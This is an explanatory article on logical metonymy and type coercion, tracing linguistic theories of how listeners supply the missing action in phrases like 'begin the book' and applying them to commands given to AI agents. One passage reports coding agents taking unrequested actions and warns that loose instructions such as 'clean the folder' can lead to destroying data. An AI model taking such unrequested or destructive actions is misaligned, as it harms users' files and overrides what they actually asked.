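# Logical metonymy and type coercion in instructions to AI systems

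## Commands that name a thing but not the action

"Finish the report" and "start the database" are everyday instructions that people now give to AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by taking actions such as editing files or running commands. Each instruction names a thing but not what to do with it. "Finish the report" may mean writing the two missing sections, proofreading a complete draft, adding the charts and sending the file to a client, or just reading to the last page and reporting what is there. "Start the database" can mean launching a database server that is not running, creating an empty database, designing the tables, loading the first records, or moving the data from an older system.

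Linguists call this kind of phrase a logical metonymy. Its verb calls for an event but takes a thing as its object. In their stock example, "begin the book", the listener fills in the missing action, such as reading or writing, usually without noticing that it was missing. Linguists took up the subject in the late 1980s, long before the agents existed, and worked mostly on descriptive sentences such as "the student began the book". "Finish the report" fits their definition well. "Start the database" is less certain, because "start" can also mean to set a thing running, as in "start the engine", and on that reading no action is missing.

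### The basic terms

The definition depends on the difference between entity nouns, which name things, such as "report" or "pizza", and event nouns, which name things that happen, such as "meeting" or "journey". A few nouns, called dual nouns, do both. "Breakfast" can mean the food on the table or a meal that lasts half an hour, and programmers use "build" for both the process of compiling a program and the program that results.

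A noun's own type can differ from the type its context requires. In *A graph-based analysis of semantic types and coercion in contextualized word embeddings*, Chen and Yavaş (2026) distinguish the two by covering the noun and asking which other words could replace it. In "The conference with James Stickley lasted for more than an hour", "meeting", "match" or "argument" could replace "conference". These are all events, so the context requires an event, and a conference is one. In "I finished the pizza", the types do not match, because a pizza is food and "finish" normally goes with an activity.

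"Finish" is an aspectual verb. Elazar, Basmov and colleagues (2020), in *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing*, use the linguist Beth Levin's definition of these as verbs that describe beginning, continuing or ending an activity, and they work with "start", "begin", "continue" and "finish". When the object of such a verb names an event, the sentence doesn't leave out an action. Zarcone (2014), in *Event Knowledge and Models of Logical Metonymy Interpretation*, compares two sentences about the novelist Jack Kerouac. When Kerouac "began the journey" across America, the journey is the event that began. When he "began the book around 1949 in New York", the reader understands that he began writing it. The unstated writing is the covert event. Zarcone calls the version that includes the verb, "began writing the book", the long form.

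The phrase "began the book" is an example of logical metonymy. It is a metonymy because the name of a part (the book) stands for a larger whole (writing the book). It is "logical" because the grammatical object of "began", which is "the book", differs from its logical object, which is the writing.

In ordinary talk, people leave many other things unsaid without creating this kind of gap. Zarcone mentions "The woman stirred her coffee", from which most people infer that she used a spoon. A listener can understand what the woman did without thinking of the spoon, but must supply an event for "Kerouac began the book" to know what Kerouac began.

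Type coercion is the process by which listeners make sense of a noun that does not fit its verb. Linguists took the term from programming, where a language may convert a number to text when the number appears in a place meant for text. *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how an interpreter, rather than rejecting "begin the book" as ill-formed, uses the meaning of "book" to construct a reading that suits the verb, such as "begin reading the book". Linguists call this complement coercion when the mismatched noun is the object of the verb, as in "begin the book" and "finish the report".

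"Coercion" is a broader term than "logical metonymy". Zarcone's example is a telegraph that "clicked all night". A click lasts only an instant, so the reader infers a long series of clicks. Chen and Yavaş also apply the word to a stadium that "was roaring", where the reader must think of the people inside. They labelled nearly 1,600 sentences from a corpus of books and marked 81 of them, about 5%, as some kind of coercion, so a noun usually fits its context. Zarcone prefers "logical metonymy" for the begin-the-book cases partly because it is more neutral. Calling them type coercion assumes that the listener changes something's type, which some accounts dispute.

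A listener infers the missing event from context. Elazar and colleagues give the example "I started a new book I bought last week". After "I started", the event could be reading, writing, eating, watching or many other things. "A new book" rules out eating and leaves reading and writing about equally plausible. "I bought last week" then makes reading more likely, since people seldom buy a book in order to write it. Zarcone's examples pair the same noun with three different events. When Kerouac, a writer, began the book, he began writing it. When a narrator found *On the Road* in a second-hand bookshop and "began the book" on getting home, the narrator began reading it. When a goat begins Kerouac's book, the goat is eating it.

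In two of those examples, the reader can infer the action largely from the subject of the sentence, because writers write and goats eat. The subject of a command is just "you", so the listener has to rely on knowledge of the situation instead. An editor or an author told to "finish the report" can infer the action from what their job usually involves. An AI assistant that writes, edits and summarises reports for the same person on the same day can infer much less from its role.

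### Ordinary metonymy and ellipsis

People usually know metonymy from phrases like "the White House said", in which a building stands for the officials who work there. *ConMeC* (Ghosh and Jiang, 2025), a collection of 6,000 sentences for testing whether programs can detect metonymy, sorts the common cases into six kinds. A container can stand for its contents ("the man sips the glass"), a product for its producer (a magazine that "wrote" something) and a place for the people in it ("the city celebrated the festival"). A producer can also stand for the product, a cause for its result and a possession for the person who has it. In all six kinds, one thing stands for another and the sentence states the action, such as sipping, writing or celebrating.

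When "the White House" stands for a spokesman, substituting "a spokesman" makes the sentence literal and complete. Changing the noun in "finish the report" doesn't help, because "finish the document" and "finish the PDF" still leave out the action. Only a verb can supply it, as in "finish writing the report" or "finish checking the report".

The substitution is a more reliable guide than the labels, because researchers apply the labels differently. Ghosh and Jiang classify the celebrating city as metonymy, while Chen and Yavaş classify the roaring stadium as coercion, although a place stands for a crowd in both sentences. Neither sentence is a logical metonymy, because no action is left out.

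A phrase can combine ordinary and logical metonymy. Zarcone analyzes "completed Rushdie", a phrase from an earlier reading experiment. The reader must first infer that "Rushdie" means the novelist Salman Rushdie's books, which is ordinary metonymy, and then that "completed" means finished reading them, which is logical metonymy. Office instructions often do the same. In an accountant's office, someone told to "finish Henderson" must infer that "Henderson" means that client's tax return and then work out what remains to be done on it, which they could get wrong even if they chose the right return.

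Ellipsis also leaves a gap, but earlier words usually supply what is missing. In "Priya proofread the budget, and Tom did too", the first clause shows that Tom proofread the budget. In the command "Proofread chapter one, then chapter two", the listener carries the verb over to chapter two. Without earlier words, a listener can't tell from "Tom did too" what Tom did. "Finish the report" can still open a conversation, because the listener can work out the missing verb without an earlier one to copy.

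Earlier conversation can still influence the choice of action. If a manager mentions that Sam has been translating the manual and then asks a colleague to finish the manual, translating is the obvious action to infer. But if the colleague knows that Sam handed in a full translation yesterday, the manager probably means the layout or a last check, which is equally compatible with the grammar of the request.

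### The trigger question and the source question

Zarcone divides the research on logical metonymy into two problems. The trigger problem is what sets off the search for a covert event, and the source problem is where that event comes from. Zarcone, Padó and Lenci (2014) make the same division in *Type and Thematic Fit in Logical Metonymy*, but call the source problem the "range question" because it also concerns how many different events a phrase can call up.

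Under one definition, a mismatch between an aspectual verb and an entity noun triggers the search for a missing action. Zarcone warns that this definition may not be good enough, and some phrases do not fit it. Elazar and colleagues give "I started a new company", which has an aspectual verb and a noun that does not name an event. Listeners don't look for a missing action, because "started" here means "founded". Similarly, "Finish the table", said to a carpenter, may be a request to varnish it. A theory of the trigger has to explain how listeners tell these phrases from "I started a new book", which has the same grammar.

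The source question covers which events are candidates, where the listener's knowledge of them is stored, and how the listener retrieves the right one. The noun itself may carry the information, so that knowing the word "book" includes knowing what a book is for and how one comes into being (the telic and agentive roles, in the theory that made the idea famous). Or the listener may work out the event from general knowledge of the world. The goat example is hard to explain from the noun alone, since a dictionary entry for "book" is unlikely to include being eaten.

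An agent can misjudge whether a command leaves out an action, or recognize that it does and choose the wrong one. Suppose a user types "start the database" and wants the server running. An agent that begins to design tables has made the first error, because it assumed a missing action where there was none. If a user types "finish the report" and wants it proofread, an agent that writes a new conclusion has made the second error. The two errors need different remedies. A better list of things people do with databases would not prevent the first, because the command was already complete.

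### Commands and descriptions

The reader of a description can often leave the covert event vague. A colleague told that "Maria finished the report on Tuesday" may never settle whether Maria wrote it or read it, and may lose nothing by that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* explains how commands differ, using an example from Elizabeth Anscombe. A man shops from his wife's list while a detective writes down what he buys. At the till the two lists are identical, but if the cart doesn't match the husband's list, the cart is wrong, whereas if it doesn't match the detective's, the list is wrong. Assertions, like the detective's list, aim to match the world, while a command, like the husband's list, is satisfied only when somebody changes the world to match it. To carry out "finish the report", the listener has to choose whether to write, check or send it, even if the speaker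 never thought about the choice. A reader who misunderstands a description holds a false belief, which the next sentence may correct, but an agent that misunderstands a command has by then changed a file or a running system, sometimes permanently.

A similar problem arises with coding agents. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety document for a programming model, warns that seemingly simple instructions such as "clean the folder" or "reset the branch" can involve operations that destroy data. These are not strictly logical metonymies, because "clean" and "reset" name an action, but they name it so loosely that the agent must still choose the operation. It could tidy up a few temporary files or delete the folder and everything in it. OpenAI reported that its later model GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to take actions the user had not asked for, though the absolute rates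 were low. Such actions are even harder to identify with "finish the report", because the user asked for an action without naming one.

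## The theory that the noun supplies the action, 1988 to 1995

The first detailed theory of where the missing action comes from held that the noun supplies it. A listener who hears "begin the book" gets the actions of reading and writing from the meaning of "book". James Pustejovsky, of the computer science department at Brandeis University, developed the theory in papers from 1988 on, some with colleagues, and in a 1995 book. He relied on an idea from programming that two other researchers had brought into linguistics.

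### The loan from programming

In *Temporal Ontology and Temporal Reference*, Moens and Steedman (1988) were studying tense, not missing actions in particular. They sorted events by whether they take time and whether they leave behind a result that matters to the conversation. A hiccup takes no time and leaves no such result. Climbing is a process because it takes time but has no set end. Climbing to the top is an accomplishment because it also takes time but ends in a change.

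The English progressive ("was climbing") requires a process, because only something that lasts can be under way. A hiccup is over at once, so listeners interpret "Sandra was hiccupping" in two stages. They first turn the single hiccup into a process, a series of hiccups, and then take that process to be under way. Moens and Steedman described the progressive as a function that "coerces" its input to the right type, by a "loose analogy" with type coercion in programming.

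The analogy between programming and language holds up to a point. When a program joins the text "Room " to the number 7, or a listener hears "was hiccupping", an operation receives a different type from the one it requires, and an implicit conversion resolves the mismatch. If no conversion is available, the program stops with a type error, but the sentence only sounds wrong. Moens and Steedman's example is "The star has twinkled", which is odd because a hearer can't think of any lasting result of a twinkle.

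Converting the number 7 to text always gives the same result and adds nothing to the number, but a listener can convert "Roger was running a mile" in more than one way. The listener can drop the end of the run and picture Roger partway round the track, or treat the whole mile as a unit that Roger ran repeatedly. If the speaker adds that Roger is up to three miles this week, the listener takes the second reading. In Moens and Steedman's account, every such conversion depends on knowledge and context, which play no part in turning 7 into text. A listener who interprets "the book" as reading the book also adds an action that no word in the phrase mentions.

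### Four roles for a noun

In the article *The Generative Lexicon*, which shares its title with his later book, Pustejovsky (1991) applied coercion to verbs and their objects. He objected to adding a new sense of the verb for each shift in meaning. "Mary finished the cigarette" means that she finished smoking it, and "Mary finished her beer" means that she finished drinking it. A dictionary that lists senses would need one sense of "finish" for smoking, one for drinking, and another for each further kind of object. Pustejovsky kept a single sense of "finish" and attributed the difference to the nouns.

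He gave each noun four roles, which he called its qualia, partly inspired by Aristotle's theory of explanation. The constitutive role covers a thing's parts and material. The formal role covers what sets it apart from other things, such as its shape or size. The telic role is its purpose, and the agentive role is what brings it into being. The table gives his entries for "novel" and "dictionary" in plain words. The last column adds similar entries for "report" as an illustration.

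| Role | "novel" | "dictionary" | "report" (illustration) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutive | a narrative | an alphabetical listing | findings, in sections |
| Formal | a book or disk | a book or disk | a document or file |
| Telic | reading | looking things up | reading |
| Agentive | writing | compiling | writing |

The telic and agentive roles contain events, so they can supply the event that "begin" needs. They also help explain other phrases, which makes the theory seem less ad hoc. A fast car drives fast, a fast typist types fast, and a fast motorway is one on which cars travel fast. Pustejovsky derived all three meanings from a single sense of "fast" that applies to the noun's telic event.

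Some nouns need more information than a single entry holds. *Polysemy and coercion*, a later treatment, uses the pair "The book is heavy" and "The book is interesting". The first sentence describes the book as an object, and the second describes its content. Pustejovsky gave such nouns a complex type, also called a dot object, which combines the two. Bos, Buitelaar and Mineur point out in *Bridging as Coercive Accommodation* that the two sides of a book have different parts and typical events. The physical book has a cover and pages, and people print and shelve it. The text has a title and paragraphs, and people write and read it. In *What GPT-4 Knows about Aspectual Coercion*, Im and Lee (2024) add a third side, the book as goods, which people buy and sell.

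A complex type widens the choice of events in "begin the book". A bookbinder who begins the book is working on the paper, and a print shop told to finish the report will probably bind it. The clash between verb and noun remains, because "begin" takes an event, and paper, text and goods are all things. (Dual nouns such as "build", which pair a thing with an event, are a separate case.)

### From clash to finished meaning

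Pustejovsky's rule for combining a verb with its object has three possible outcomes. If the object already has the type that the verb requires, the two combine directly. If it doesn't, but an operation available for the object yields that type, the verb combines with the result. Otherwise, the result is a type error.

"John began the book" goes through the second outcome:

1. "Begin" requires an event. Pustejovsky specifies a transition, meaning an event that leads to a new state, and he counts reading a novel and writing one as transitions.
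2. "The book" denotes an object, so the types clash.
3. The clash sets off a search for any transition in the noun's entry. There are two, shown here in simplified notation, where λy marks a blank for the person who acts and λe a blank for the event:
   - telic: λy λe. read(e, y, the book)
   - agentive: λy λe. write(e, y, the book)
4. One of them takes the place of the object. With the telic event, the result is begin(λy λe. read(e, y, the book))(John).
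5. The subject of "began" also fills the blank for the reader, which gives begin(λe. read(e, John, the book))(John). In words, John began an event in which John reads the book.

With the agentive event at step 4, the same procedure gives "John began to write the book". It changes only the meaning of the object, leaving the grammar of the sentence as it was and adding no silent verb.

"Finish the report" works the same way. "Finish" requires an event, a report is a document, and the entry in the table offers reading and writing. The subject of the command is the unspoken "you", so the two finished meanings are:

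- finish(λe. read(e, you, the report))(you)
- finish(λe. write(e, you, the report))(you)

The "you" inside the brackets makes the person who receives the command the reader, although a report is often meant for somebody else to read. *On the Proper Role of Coercion in Semantic Typing* (Pustejovsky and Bouillon, 1994) gives a reason for this. It distinguishes a control sense of "begin", in which the subject carries out the event, from a raising sense, as in "It began to rain", in which nobody does. Commands require the control sense. If "finish" works the same way, an assistant told to finish the report can't satisfy the command by waiting for the client to finish reading it.

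Pustejovsky also noticed that "complete", unlike "finish", tends to pick the agentive event of its object. "Complete the report" therefore suggests writing it, while "finish the report" could also mean reading it. A person who wants the missing sections written can make the instruction clearer, though not unambiguous, by replacing "finish" with "complete".

### Restrictions on the missing action

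English speakers don't usually understand "Mary began the highway" to mean that she began driving on it, even though driving is an event connected with highways. The theory therefore needs to restrict which events a noun can supply.

Some failures come from the noun. "Mary began a rock" is bad because people don't make rocks and rocks have no standard purpose, so the noun's entry contains no suitable event. "Mary began a dictionary" is fine if Mary is compiling one, but it can hardly mean that she began looking words up. Pustejovsky argued that this is because "begin" requires a transition, and looking words up is a process with no built-in end.

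Pustejovsky and Bouillon used the same restriction to explain why "begin the symphony" doesn't mean begin listening to it and "begin the highway" doesn't mean begin driving on it. They classed listening and driving as processes, which the restriction excludes, and performing a symphony and building a highway as transitions, which it allows. This classification is open to doubt. Listening to a symphony ends with the last movement, just as reading a novel ends with the last page, so it is not clear why only the reading should count as a transition.

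Godard and Jayez (1993), in *Towards a proper treatment of coercion phenomena*, had explained the symphony differently. They studied the French verb "commencer" and concluded that its subject must control the object itself, usually by changing it. "Begin a house" means begin building it, "begin the wine" means begin drinking it, and "begin the bathroom" may mean begin painting or cleaning it. But "begin a stone" doesn't mean begin moving it, and "begin the Gobi desert" doesn't mean begin crossing it, because these actions don't change the stone or the desert.

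Reading is the difficult case for this rule because a reader leaves the book unchanged. Godard and Jayez reply that readers interpret signs and so add a layer of information to the book, whereas listeners only react to sounds. This is the least convincing step in their account, since someone who follows the themes of a symphony is also interpreting.

Their other restrictions stand on firmer ground, at least for French, and each has sentences that break it:

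- **The subject must act intentionally.** "The acid has begun the destruction of the marble" is unacceptable in French, because acid has no intentions. With a verb in place of the noun, as in "the acid has begun to attack the marble", the sentence is fine.
- **The subject must control the event and not just set it off.** Teams can begin a match, but "The referee began the match" is odd, because the referee only gives the signal. Similarly, a person who begins a lecture is delivering it and not listening to it.
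- **The object must have limits.** Jean can begin "the cheese" but not "some cheese", because an unlimited quantity has no first part. Pustejovsky and Bouillon accept this restriction and derive it from their own theory. Nagy (2009) cites a parallel from their paper of the following year, "I finished chocolate".

Godard and Jayez supply English glosses and not translations, and some English speakers will accept the sentence about the referee.

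Im and Lee give a later version of the restrictions for English. The subject must be animate, which excludes "The rock began the book". The missing event must take time, so "John began the book" can't mean that he began losing it, because losing something happens in an instant. The missing verb must take only a subject and an object, so speakers can't shorten "John began giving me books" to "John began me books". Unlike Pustejovsky and Bouillon, Im and Lee allow processes as well as accomplishments. Linguists working in the same framework therefore disagree about whether the missing event needs a natural end or only some duration.

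The choice of restriction affects what "finish the report" can mean. Sending a file takes an instant and doesn't change its contents, so neither Im and Lee nor Godard and Jayez would accept it as the missing action, although the person giving the order may well expect the report to be sent. Proofreading, formatting and adding charts all take time and change the report. If Godard and Jayez's rule extends from "begin" to "finish", it allows all three, but an entry for "report" that contains only reading and writing does not.

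### A choice between reading and writing

None of the restrictions so far distinguishes reading a report from writing one. Pustejovsky left the choice open on purpose. He held that a theory of word meaning should specify which interpretations are available but need not predict which one people prefer. He also accepted that context can produce an indefinite number of further interpretations, and he thought the noun's entry contains only a small set of defaults.

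Bos and colleagues show that context easily overrules the defaults. They imagine a literary and culinary society's dinner where every dish is shaped like a book, so a guest who begins a book there begins eating it. Im and Lee make the same point with a book-shaped chocolate. In *Lexical Meaning in Context*, the philosopher of language Nicholas Asher notes that if Sheila enjoyed a book and Sheila is a cat, she probably enjoyed clawing it or sleeping on it. As with the goat that begins Kerouac's book, the event comes from outside the noun's entry. Critics from pragmatics soon asked whether the entry should contain events at all.

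The subject of the sentence can also influence the choice between the defaults. Im and Lee observe that "The writer began the book" favours writing, although reading remains possible. The theory cannot account for this kind of preference, because its type check accepts both events without ranking them.

A reader of "John began the book" can leave open whether John began reading or writing it. An AI agent equipped only with Pustejovsky's rule and the lexical entry for "report" could not act on "finish the report" without some further way to choose between two well-formed instructions, to read the document or to write it. If the user wanted proofreading, neither instruction would be right. An engineer could add proofreading, formatting and fact-checking to the entry, but the agent would then have more options and still no way to choose among them.

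"Start the database" causes a different difficulty. If the purpose of a database is to store and look up data, the transition rule excludes that action, because it is a process without a natural end. The remaining interpretation is building the database, so an agent that followed the derivation would wrongly design tables for a user who only wants the server running.

### Whether the noun itself changes

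Godard and Jayez also argued against the idea that "the book" turns into an event. If it did, later words in the sentence should be able to refer to it as an event. In one of their French examples, Jean "began his book at ten and did not leave it all night". The French verb used for "leave" takes a thing, not an activity, so "it" must still be the book. One can say that Jean began a huge book, but not that he began "a book which will last two hours", even if reading it will take that long. One can also say that he began, and finally ate, the same salmon, although "eat" requires food, not an event. In an everyday instruction such as "Finish the report and email it to Dana", "it" is likewise a document.

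Godard and Jayez therefore left the noun alone and enriched the verb. They proposed that "begin" with a thing as its object includes an abstract event of changing that thing, and context fills in the details. They also pointed out that verbs in the same family behave differently. French speakers can say they began or finished a book but not that they "stopped" one, and English speakers likewise say "stopped reading the book". Pustejovsky and Bouillon replied that the verbs differ in semantic type but said they had no space to explain how. In *Complement Coercion and the Semantics of Aspectual Verbs*, O'Brien (2012) still argued that the type-shift account wrongly excludes some sentences with joined objects and extends coercion to too many aspectual verbs.

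Asher's later formal account also preserves the noun. Asher and Luo explain that "the book" must keep its ordinary meaning however the mismatch is handled, so the change happens in how the verb and its object combine (the predication). A verb such as "enjoy" permits an extra function that inserts an event between the two. Asher and Luo describe the type of this event as unspecified at first. Its value depends on the object and on the verb's other arguments, so the event can differ when a cat and a novelist enjoy the same book. The value has to start out open because one verb may need several. In "Julie enjoyed a book and Isabel a movie", a single "enjoyed" covers both reading and watching. "John began the book" can still mean that he began reading or writing it, as in Pustejovsky's derivation, but a later "it" can refer to the book. The account explains the grammar better, but it still needs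 some source of knowledge to fill in the event.

### Coercion in early language systems

Engineers found similar mismatches in questions that people typed into databases. Stallard (1993), in *Two Kinds of Metonymy*, describes DELPHI, a system that answered questions about air travel. Users asked "Which airlines fly from Boston to Denver?", but the database defined flying only for flights. DELPHI used a stored relation to link each flight to its airline. The question states the action, and the missing item is an entry in a table of flights, so this is not quite logical metonymy, but Stallard saw it as close to what Pustejovsky had described.

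The system had to decide whether to list airlines or flights. A list of flights is a reasonable answer to "Which wide-body jets serve dinner?" but would be an absurd answer to the question about airlines. Stallard's explanation is that cooperative speakers don't add descriptions that fail to narrow anything down. Every flight belongs to some airline, so "flights that belong to an airline" picks out the same set as "flights", and a user who wanted flights would have asked for them.

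DELPHI also had to supply the same unstated flight for every verb in a question. The answer to "Which airlines flying from Boston to Denver leave at 3 pm?" should not include an airline whose Denver flight leaves at noon and whose 3 pm flight goes somewhere else. A procedure that repairs each verb separately makes this mistake. An agent told to "finish the report and then check it" could make a similar mistake by writing one file and checking another.

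Conversions of the airline kind were common in the more than 5,000 real queries that Stallard's team studied, and allowing them cut the system's weighted error by 27%. But Stallard treated the choice of linking relation as a separate problem. He also mentioned Jerry Hobbs's earlier work on metonymy in a message-processing system, where the question of what to display did not come up.

Bouaud, Bachimont and Zweigenbaum (1996), in *Processing Metonymy*, did try to choose the relation. Their program was part of Menelas, a system that read French hospital discharge summaries about heart disease and assigned medical codes. Doctors wrote about an angioplasty "of the stenosis", "of segment II" or "of Mr X", and in each case meant a procedure that widens a segment of an artery. Instead of four roles per noun, the program used a model of the medical domain with about 1,800 types of concept, which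 it searched for a path between the two concepts in the phrase. The concepts kept their types, as nouns do in Asher's account.

The wider search made it harder to choose a path. For "angioplasty of segment II" alone, the program found 6,063 possible paths. It ranked them by criteria such as how short they were and how specific the knowledge behind them was, and picked one at random if several still tied. In a test on 37 summaries, some of which the developers had used while building the system, Menelas as a whole found 48% of the correct codes, and 63% of the codes it assigned were right.

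## World knowledge and probability enter the account, 1998 to 2003

Pustejovsky's theory allows two actions for "finish the report", reading and writing, but gives no way to choose between them. In 1998 two philosophers objected that a noun's meaning should not contain any actions. That same year two computational linguists proposed that the noun supplies a default action, which context can override. By 2003 one of those linguists had helped build a model that ranked the possible actions by probability, using counts from a large collection of English texts.

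### The objection that nouns contain no actions

Researchers already disagreed about how much information a dictionary entry should contain. Pustejovsky acknowledged in 1991 that some of them, including Jerry Hobbs and Robert Wilensky, saw no boundary between knowing a word and knowing about the world, but he thought there were good reasons to draw one.

In *The Emptiness of the Lexicon*, Fodor and Lepore (1998) argued that a word's lexical entry contains very little information. They rejected Pustejovsky's argument that speakers can use words in new ways only because lexical entries are complex, and they defended a form of atomism, the view that a word's meaning has no internal parts. On this view, "book" just refers to books, and the fact that people read and write them is knowledge about books rather than part of the word's meaning.

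Pustejovsky took "Harry wants another cigarette" to mean that Harry wants to smoke one, with the noun supplying the idea of smoking. Fodor and Lepore revived an older analysis in which "want" plus a noun always contains the same unspoken verb, "have". The sentence then means that Harry wants to have another cigarette, and the hearer guesses that he will smoke it. This better explains why the sentence is still true if Harry wants the cigarette for a friend.

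The analysis with a hidden "have" is hard to extend to "begin" and "finish". "Harry began to have the book" isn't what people mean by "Harry began the book", and no other single verb works for every object. If the hidden verb changed with the noun, the noun would again help determine it, which Fodor and Lepore wanted to avoid.

Pustejovsky replied the same year in *Generativity and Explanation in Semantics* that Fodor and Lepore had misread his theory and took an unconstructive view of the whole study of meaning. He listed the problems his framework tried to solve, such as how a word comes to mean different things in different contexts and how new senses arise when words combine. Wilks sided with Pustejovsky in *The “Fodor”-FODOR fallacy bites back* in 1999. He complained that on Fodor and Lepore's view the entry for a word is just an empty symbol, often the same word in a different typeface,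 so that the meaning of "book" is BOOK.

The complaint is a serious one for anyone who builds a language system, because a program with the entry BOOK still has to learn that people read books. But Fodor and Lepore could reply that the program should get this from an encyclopedia. Both sides agree that a listener needs the knowledge, but they disagree about whether it belongs in the word's lexical entry. The disagreement matters most when the usual action conflicts with the situation.

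### A default that context can override

Lascarides and Copestake, in *Pragmatics and Word Meaning*, divided the work between the dictionary and the context. They used "enjoy", which behaves much like "begin". In their account "Mary enjoyed the book" has a firm part and a provisional part, which they marked with an asterisk. In slightly simplified notation, where e is the enjoying and e′ is whatever Mary enjoyed:

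enjoy(e, Mary, e′) and act-on(e′, Mary, the book) and \*read(e′, Mary, the book)

The firm part is that Mary enjoyed doing something to the book, which holds whatever the hearer learns later. The provisional part is that she was reading it, a default that context can cancel.

The defaults come from a hierarchy of nouns. Literature has the default action "read", and "book" inherits it. "Dictionary" is also under literature, but its own default, "refer to", replaces the inherited one. "Film" inherits "watch" from the class of visual works. A pebble has no standard purpose, so "Mary enjoyed the pebble" means only that she enjoyed doing something with it, and the sentence sounds odd unless the context explains what.

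A lexicon can list some exceptions, such as the noun "dictionary", but not all of them. If John enjoys a book made of marzipan, he is probably eating it rather than reading it. The same may be true of Mary if she is a goat, which the hearer may learn only several sentences later. A rule that only humans can read would not help much, because it would allow "the illiterate man read the book" and forbid a fairy tale in which a goat reads to her kids.

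Lascarides and Copestake therefore connected the dictionary to general reasoning with two rules:

- **Defaults Survive.** If the dictionary supplies a provisional action, the hearer normally accepts it.
- **Discourse Wins.** If everything else the hearer knows, with the provisional parts set aside, supports some conclusion, the hearer normally accepts that conclusion even when the dictionary supplies something different.

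When two such rules conflict, the more specific one prevails, just as the rule that penguins don't fly prevails over the rule that birds do. Discourse Wins has an extra condition, so it is the more specific. "The goat enjoyed the book" then works as follows:

1. The sentence gets the same analysis as the one about Mary, including the provisional reading.
2. The hearer sets the provisional part aside and considers what else is known. Goats don't normally read, so the goat was probably not reading.
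3. With the provisional part back in place, Defaults Survive supports reading and Discourse Wins supports the opposite.
4. Discourse Wins prevails, and the hearer concludes that the goat was not reading.

These steps rule out "reading" but don't supply another activity. Lascarides and Copestake infer "eating" from the surrounding text: "My goat ate the whole library. He really enjoyed your book." If the goat enjoyed eating the book, the second sentence gives a detail of the first. Otherwise, the two sentences share only a vague topic, such as things the goat did. Hearers normally avoid interpretations that leave a text poorly connected, so they choose "eating".

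If a colleague hears that Sam has been translating the manual and is then asked to finish it, the same preference explains why they take "finish" to mean "finish translating". Translating connects the two remarks, even if no dictionary entry for "manual" mentions it.

Without such a context, the account is less helpful for "finish" than for "enjoy". People usually enjoy using a thing, so one default is enough. Lascarides and Copestake noted that many other verbs allow either using the thing or making it. If the entry for "report" supplied both reading and writing as defaults, Defaults Survive would support both, and the two rules would provide no way to choose between them.

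### The case for leaving it all to context

The linguists Roberto de Almeida and Ingrid Falkum went further and rejected the lexical default. Both spoke at a workshop in Stuttgart, whose proceedings are *When arguments donʼt fit with verbs* (2011). De Almeida's talk was titled "We don't coerce", and Falkum's was "A pragmatic account of 'logical metonymy'". Pragmatics is the study of how hearers use context and general knowledge to go beyond the meanings of the words. On a purely pragmatic account, "John began the book" means only that John began doing something with the book. The hearer infers the activity from the situation rather than from the noun's lexical entry, and the noun doesn't come to refer to an event.

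This explains why a phrase that sounds wrong in isolation can sound natural in context. "John enjoyed the highway" is odd by itself. In *A Probabilistic Account of Logical Metonymy*, Lapata and Lascarides (2003) describe a story in which John takes two highways to work every morning, always enjoys the first and gets stuck in traffic on the second. There the phrase is natural, and John obviously enjoys driving on the first highway, even though the meaning of "highway" hasn't changed.

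A pragmatic account also fits requests in which the speaker has no particular verb in mind. Someone who says "finish the report" may mean "do whatever it still needs", which could include checking two figures and deleting a client's name. A lexical default fills in one specific verb, such as "write", which then has to be cancelled by context. A hearer who starts from "do something with the report" can simply open the file and see what it needs.

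Lascarides and Copestake had objected to this kind of account, partly because "John enjoyed that doorstop" sounds strange even when speaker and hearer both know that the doorstop is a book. If hearers reasoned only about the object, they would think of reading at once. This objection is not decisive, because the speaker's choice of the word "doorstop" is part of the context and directs attention to holding doors open.

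The tunnel example is stronger. "Kim began the tunnel", like "Mary began the highway", can only mean that building began. Yet "Kim began travelling through the tunnel" is acceptable, so general knowledge about tunnels can't explain why the short form lacks that meaning. A pragmatic account needs an extra restriction tied to the verb "begin", which means it is no longer purely pragmatic.

Lapata and Lascarides cite a 1997 study by Cornelia Verspoor of logical metonymies in a British corpus. Information belonging to the noun was enough to interpret 95.0% of the examples with "begin" and 95.6% of those with "finish". These figures suggest that most examples are routine, but they can't show where the knowledge is stored. The percentages would be the same whether a hearer kept the fact that people smoke cigarettes in a dictionary entry or in general memory.

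The word "default" is confusing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defaults in Semantics and Pragmatics* reports that researchers don't agree on what properties a default interpretation should have. Some of the later evidence came from experiments that timed people as they read phrases containing logical metonymy.

### Estimating the action from a corpus

Maria Lapata and Alex Lascarides built a model that ranks possible actions by how often certain words occur together in the British National Corpus, a collection of 100 million words of written and spoken English. They did not take a side in the dispute over coercion, and their model is compatible with either view because it does not use types or telic and agentive roles.

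A program could interpret "begin the coffee" by collecting every sentence in the corpus in which someone begins doing something to coffee, then choosing the most common verb. Lapata and Lascarides found only four such sentences. Two were about pouring, one about serving and one about dispensing, but none were about drinking.

They explained this with the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that cooperative speakers are brief. People leave out the verb when the action is obvious, so the most likely action is often the one missing from the corpus. The counts below support the explanation. Phrases that work as logical metonymies are more common without the verb, and phrases that sound odd without the verb occur only with it.

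| Object of "begin" | Without a verb ("begin the book") | With a verb ("begin reading the book") |
|---|---:|---:|
| book | 35 | 17 |
| story | 31 | 15 |
| sandwich | 4 | 0 |
| tunnel | 0 | 4 |
| dictionary | 0 | 3 |
| door | 0 | 18 |

Lapata and Lascarides therefore needed a method that didn't depend on finding the long form. They began with the probability of an action e, an object o and a verb v such as "begin" occurring together:

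P(e, o, v) = P(e) · P(v | e) · P(o | e, v)

P(e) is how common the action is overall. P(v | e) is how often it follows the verb, as "read" does in "begin reading". The last term is how often the action has this object when it also follows this verb, and it requires the long forms that people tend not to write. Lapata and Lascarides replaced it with P(o | e), how often the action has this object in any sentence. Their reasoning was that people watch films and don't eat them, whether they are beginning the film or enjoying it. With f for a count and N for the number of verbs in the corpus, the formula becomes:

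P(e, o, v) ≈ f(v, e) · f(o, e) / (N · f(e))

The counts came from a program that split each sentence into phrases and picked out verbs with their subjects and objects. The program made mistakes, and Lapata and Lascarides discarded some rare words and the verb "be". They still had more than a million different verb-object pairs. For f(v, e), they counted verbs followed by another verb, as in "start writing" or "start to write".

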